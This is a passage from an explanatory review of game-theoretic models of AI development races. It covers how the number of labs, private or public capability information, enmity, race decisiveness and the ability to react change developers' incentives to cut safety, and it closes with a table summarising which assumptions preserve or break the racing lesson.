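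The rise in danger as labs join depends partly on how Gan divides the hazard among them. In the main version, adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share, so each lab accounts for less of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because there are more sources of danger.

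In Gan's calibration, the lesson also requires the assumption that knowledge about safety accumulates over time. If nobody learned anything about safety during a delay, slower development would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer. Labs would go fast whether they were racing or under a common rule, and they would have nothing to gain by agreeing to stop.

### Rivals with different abilities

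Real developers may differ widely in capability and may not know it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) therefore drops the assumption that developers are identical and gives each team a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. When e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

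Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ of a point. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams. These two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe.

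Armstrong and colleagues compare this with teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with e at 1:

| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know more. Fully informed teams take big risks when they are close in capability. The leader has to cut safety until the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it, so the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives the winner a safety level of 20%, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker.

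There are exceptions. If e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know. With e at 1 and μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% if capabilities are private, but raises it from 10% to 22% if they are public.

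The lesson fails in the two cells of the table with no risk, because capability varies so much that cutting safety barely improves a team's chance of winning. The lesson also changes once teams know who is ahead. At the highest level of enmity, a team that knows it will lose gets 0 whether or not the winner is careful, so it would gain nothing if everyone were safe. The leader would gain, but would have to offer the other team something in return for agreeing.

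### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, even if its lead is tiny. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) consider this assumption extreme. Their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is an early draft of the Emery-Xu model in which losers can also cause a disaster. It adds chance to the outcome and a parameter for how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's odds.

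In a constructed example, two equally capable developers compete for a prize of 10. A developer that cuts tests gains a small lead over a careful rival but loses an expected 2 to accidents.

| Chance that a small lead wins | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 62% | 4.2 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | Harmony |

The lesson holds in the first row but fails in the second, although the prize and the accidents are the same in both. Emery and colleagues likewise find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones for most values they consider.

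They also find that the danger of public information depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals may cut more corners if they learn that they are close, but may relax if they learn that they are far apart. The first effect dominates when races are highly decisive, making public information more dangerous than private information, as in Armstrong's model. In less decisive races, the second effect dominates and public information is often safer.

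The 99% race shows how the two effects compete. Cutting tests is worthwhile in that race only if it raises a developer's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. It adds 49 points when the rivals are level and nothing when one is far ahead. If the chance that they are level is one in three, developers who don't know whether they are level expect to gain about 16 points from cutting tests, so both stay careful. If they do know, they cut tests whenever they are level. If the chance is one in two, developers who don't know expect to gain about 25 points and always cut tests, while those who know do so only half the time.

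So Armstrong's most surprising result depended on an assumption that makes the mathematics easier. His finding that more enmity makes the race riskier has held up better. It also holds in the model by Emery and colleagues. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where two states learn over time and can use a risky technology before they understand it, enmity either raises the risk or has no effect. The three models differ in their timing and in how a player wins, which is some reason to think the finding doesn't depend on those details. But they aren't fully independent, since Robert Trager worked on two of them and all three assume that a player can trade safety for a better chance of winning.

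*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a state may use a technology early partly to stop its rival from using it recklessly. Both states could then hurry because each considers itself more responsible, even if neither cares much about the prize.

### Developers that can watch and respond

Players in these contests choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, relaxes this assumption. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and each can see immediately if the other stops. The risk of disaster comes from developing the most advanced version, and it ends only when both have stopped.

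Suppose each year of development raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. If both firms continue, each gains about 4% a year, so together they would choose to stop in year 4, when the hazard reaches 4%. But a firm that continues alone gains 10%, so the race goes on until year 10, when the hazard reaches 10%. The total chance of disaster is then about 39%, compared with 8% if they stop in year 4.

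The game the two firms play changes as the danger grows. Until year 4, both would rather continue than stop, as in Deadlock. Between years 4 and 10, each wants to continue although both would be better off if they stopped, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After year 10, each would stop if the other did, as in a Stag Hunt. So even if payoffs resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma today, the firms might only need to trust each other in order to stop once the technology is more dangerous.

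Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone remains exposed to the danger and loses profits. Racing forever can also be an equilibrium if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

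In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, below the firms' top speed, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on the hazard:

- If it is low, the firms race.
- If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
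- If it is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium and racing is not.

When keeping pace is an equilibrium, neither firm gains by breaking away, because its rival would race to catch up and the risk of a disaster would grow. The first half of the lesson therefore no longer holds, even if there is no regulator and neither firm cares about the public. At intermediate hazards, though, the firms could still end up racing because each expects the other to.

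In the equilibrium where unequal firms keep pace, the firm that is behind always races. The leader may go some distance beyond what safety research supports, then pause until either the research or its rival catches up. An observer might conclude from this that only the leader cared about safety.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. Transparency helps in this model because a firm can use what it learns to respond to a rival that breaks away. It often hurts in Armstrong's model, where teams can't respond and use information only to decide how hard to compete.

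### What the models still share

All these models assume that a developer can improve its position by taking less care or going faster, and that a catastrophe would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. The models' agreement is no evidence for either assumption, so Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection applies here.

Several models also treat safety research as fixed, an assumption that is easier to overlook. Gan keeps the labs' safety effort fixed, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has safety advance at the same speed whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, has both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists this as a limitation. If researchers needed the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, slowing capability research would slow safety research too, and developers would gain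 less by holding back together than these models suggest. Adding more firms or more randomness to the models wouldn't reveal this problem.

The table shows what happens to the lesson when each assumption changes. The last three rows are about changes made in the earlier games.

| Assumption | What replaces it | Source | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | Any number of firms dividing a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Survives, with more risk as firms join; in a two-choice game, it changes to a Stag Hunt if winning has negative expected value |
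| Two levels of safety | Any level of restrictions | Polborn | Survives |
| Players who value winning equally | Players who value it differently | Polborn | Survives; the player keenest to win determines how strict an equilibrium can be |
| Two speeds | Any share of computing power for research | Gan | Survives if delay brings enough safety knowledge; fails if it brings none |
| Equal, known capabilities | Random capabilities, which may be unknown, private or public | Armstrong and colleagues | Changes; fails if capability varies enough and nobody knows who is ahead |
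| A small lead always wins | Luck also matters | Emery and colleagues | Changes; in the constructed example, it fails if luck matters enough |
| One choice, with no chance to react | Stopping for good, in view of the rival | *Racing to Ruin* | Survives at moderate danger; changes to a Stag Hunt when danger is high |
| One choice of speed | Speeds that firms can change at any time | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Fails where keeping pace is an equilibrium, because breaking away doesn't pay |
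| A single round | Repeated rounds with retaliation | Abraham and colleagues | Changes; cutting safety may not pay if the race is likely to continue |
| The same accident cost whether one or both accelerate | A separate cost when both accelerate | Constructed extension of the RAND model | Survives, changes or fails, depending on the two costs |
| An inspector who can't commit to audits | An inspector who commits in advance | Hirshleifer and Rasmusen | Fails if audits are frequent enough, because cutting safety no longer pays |
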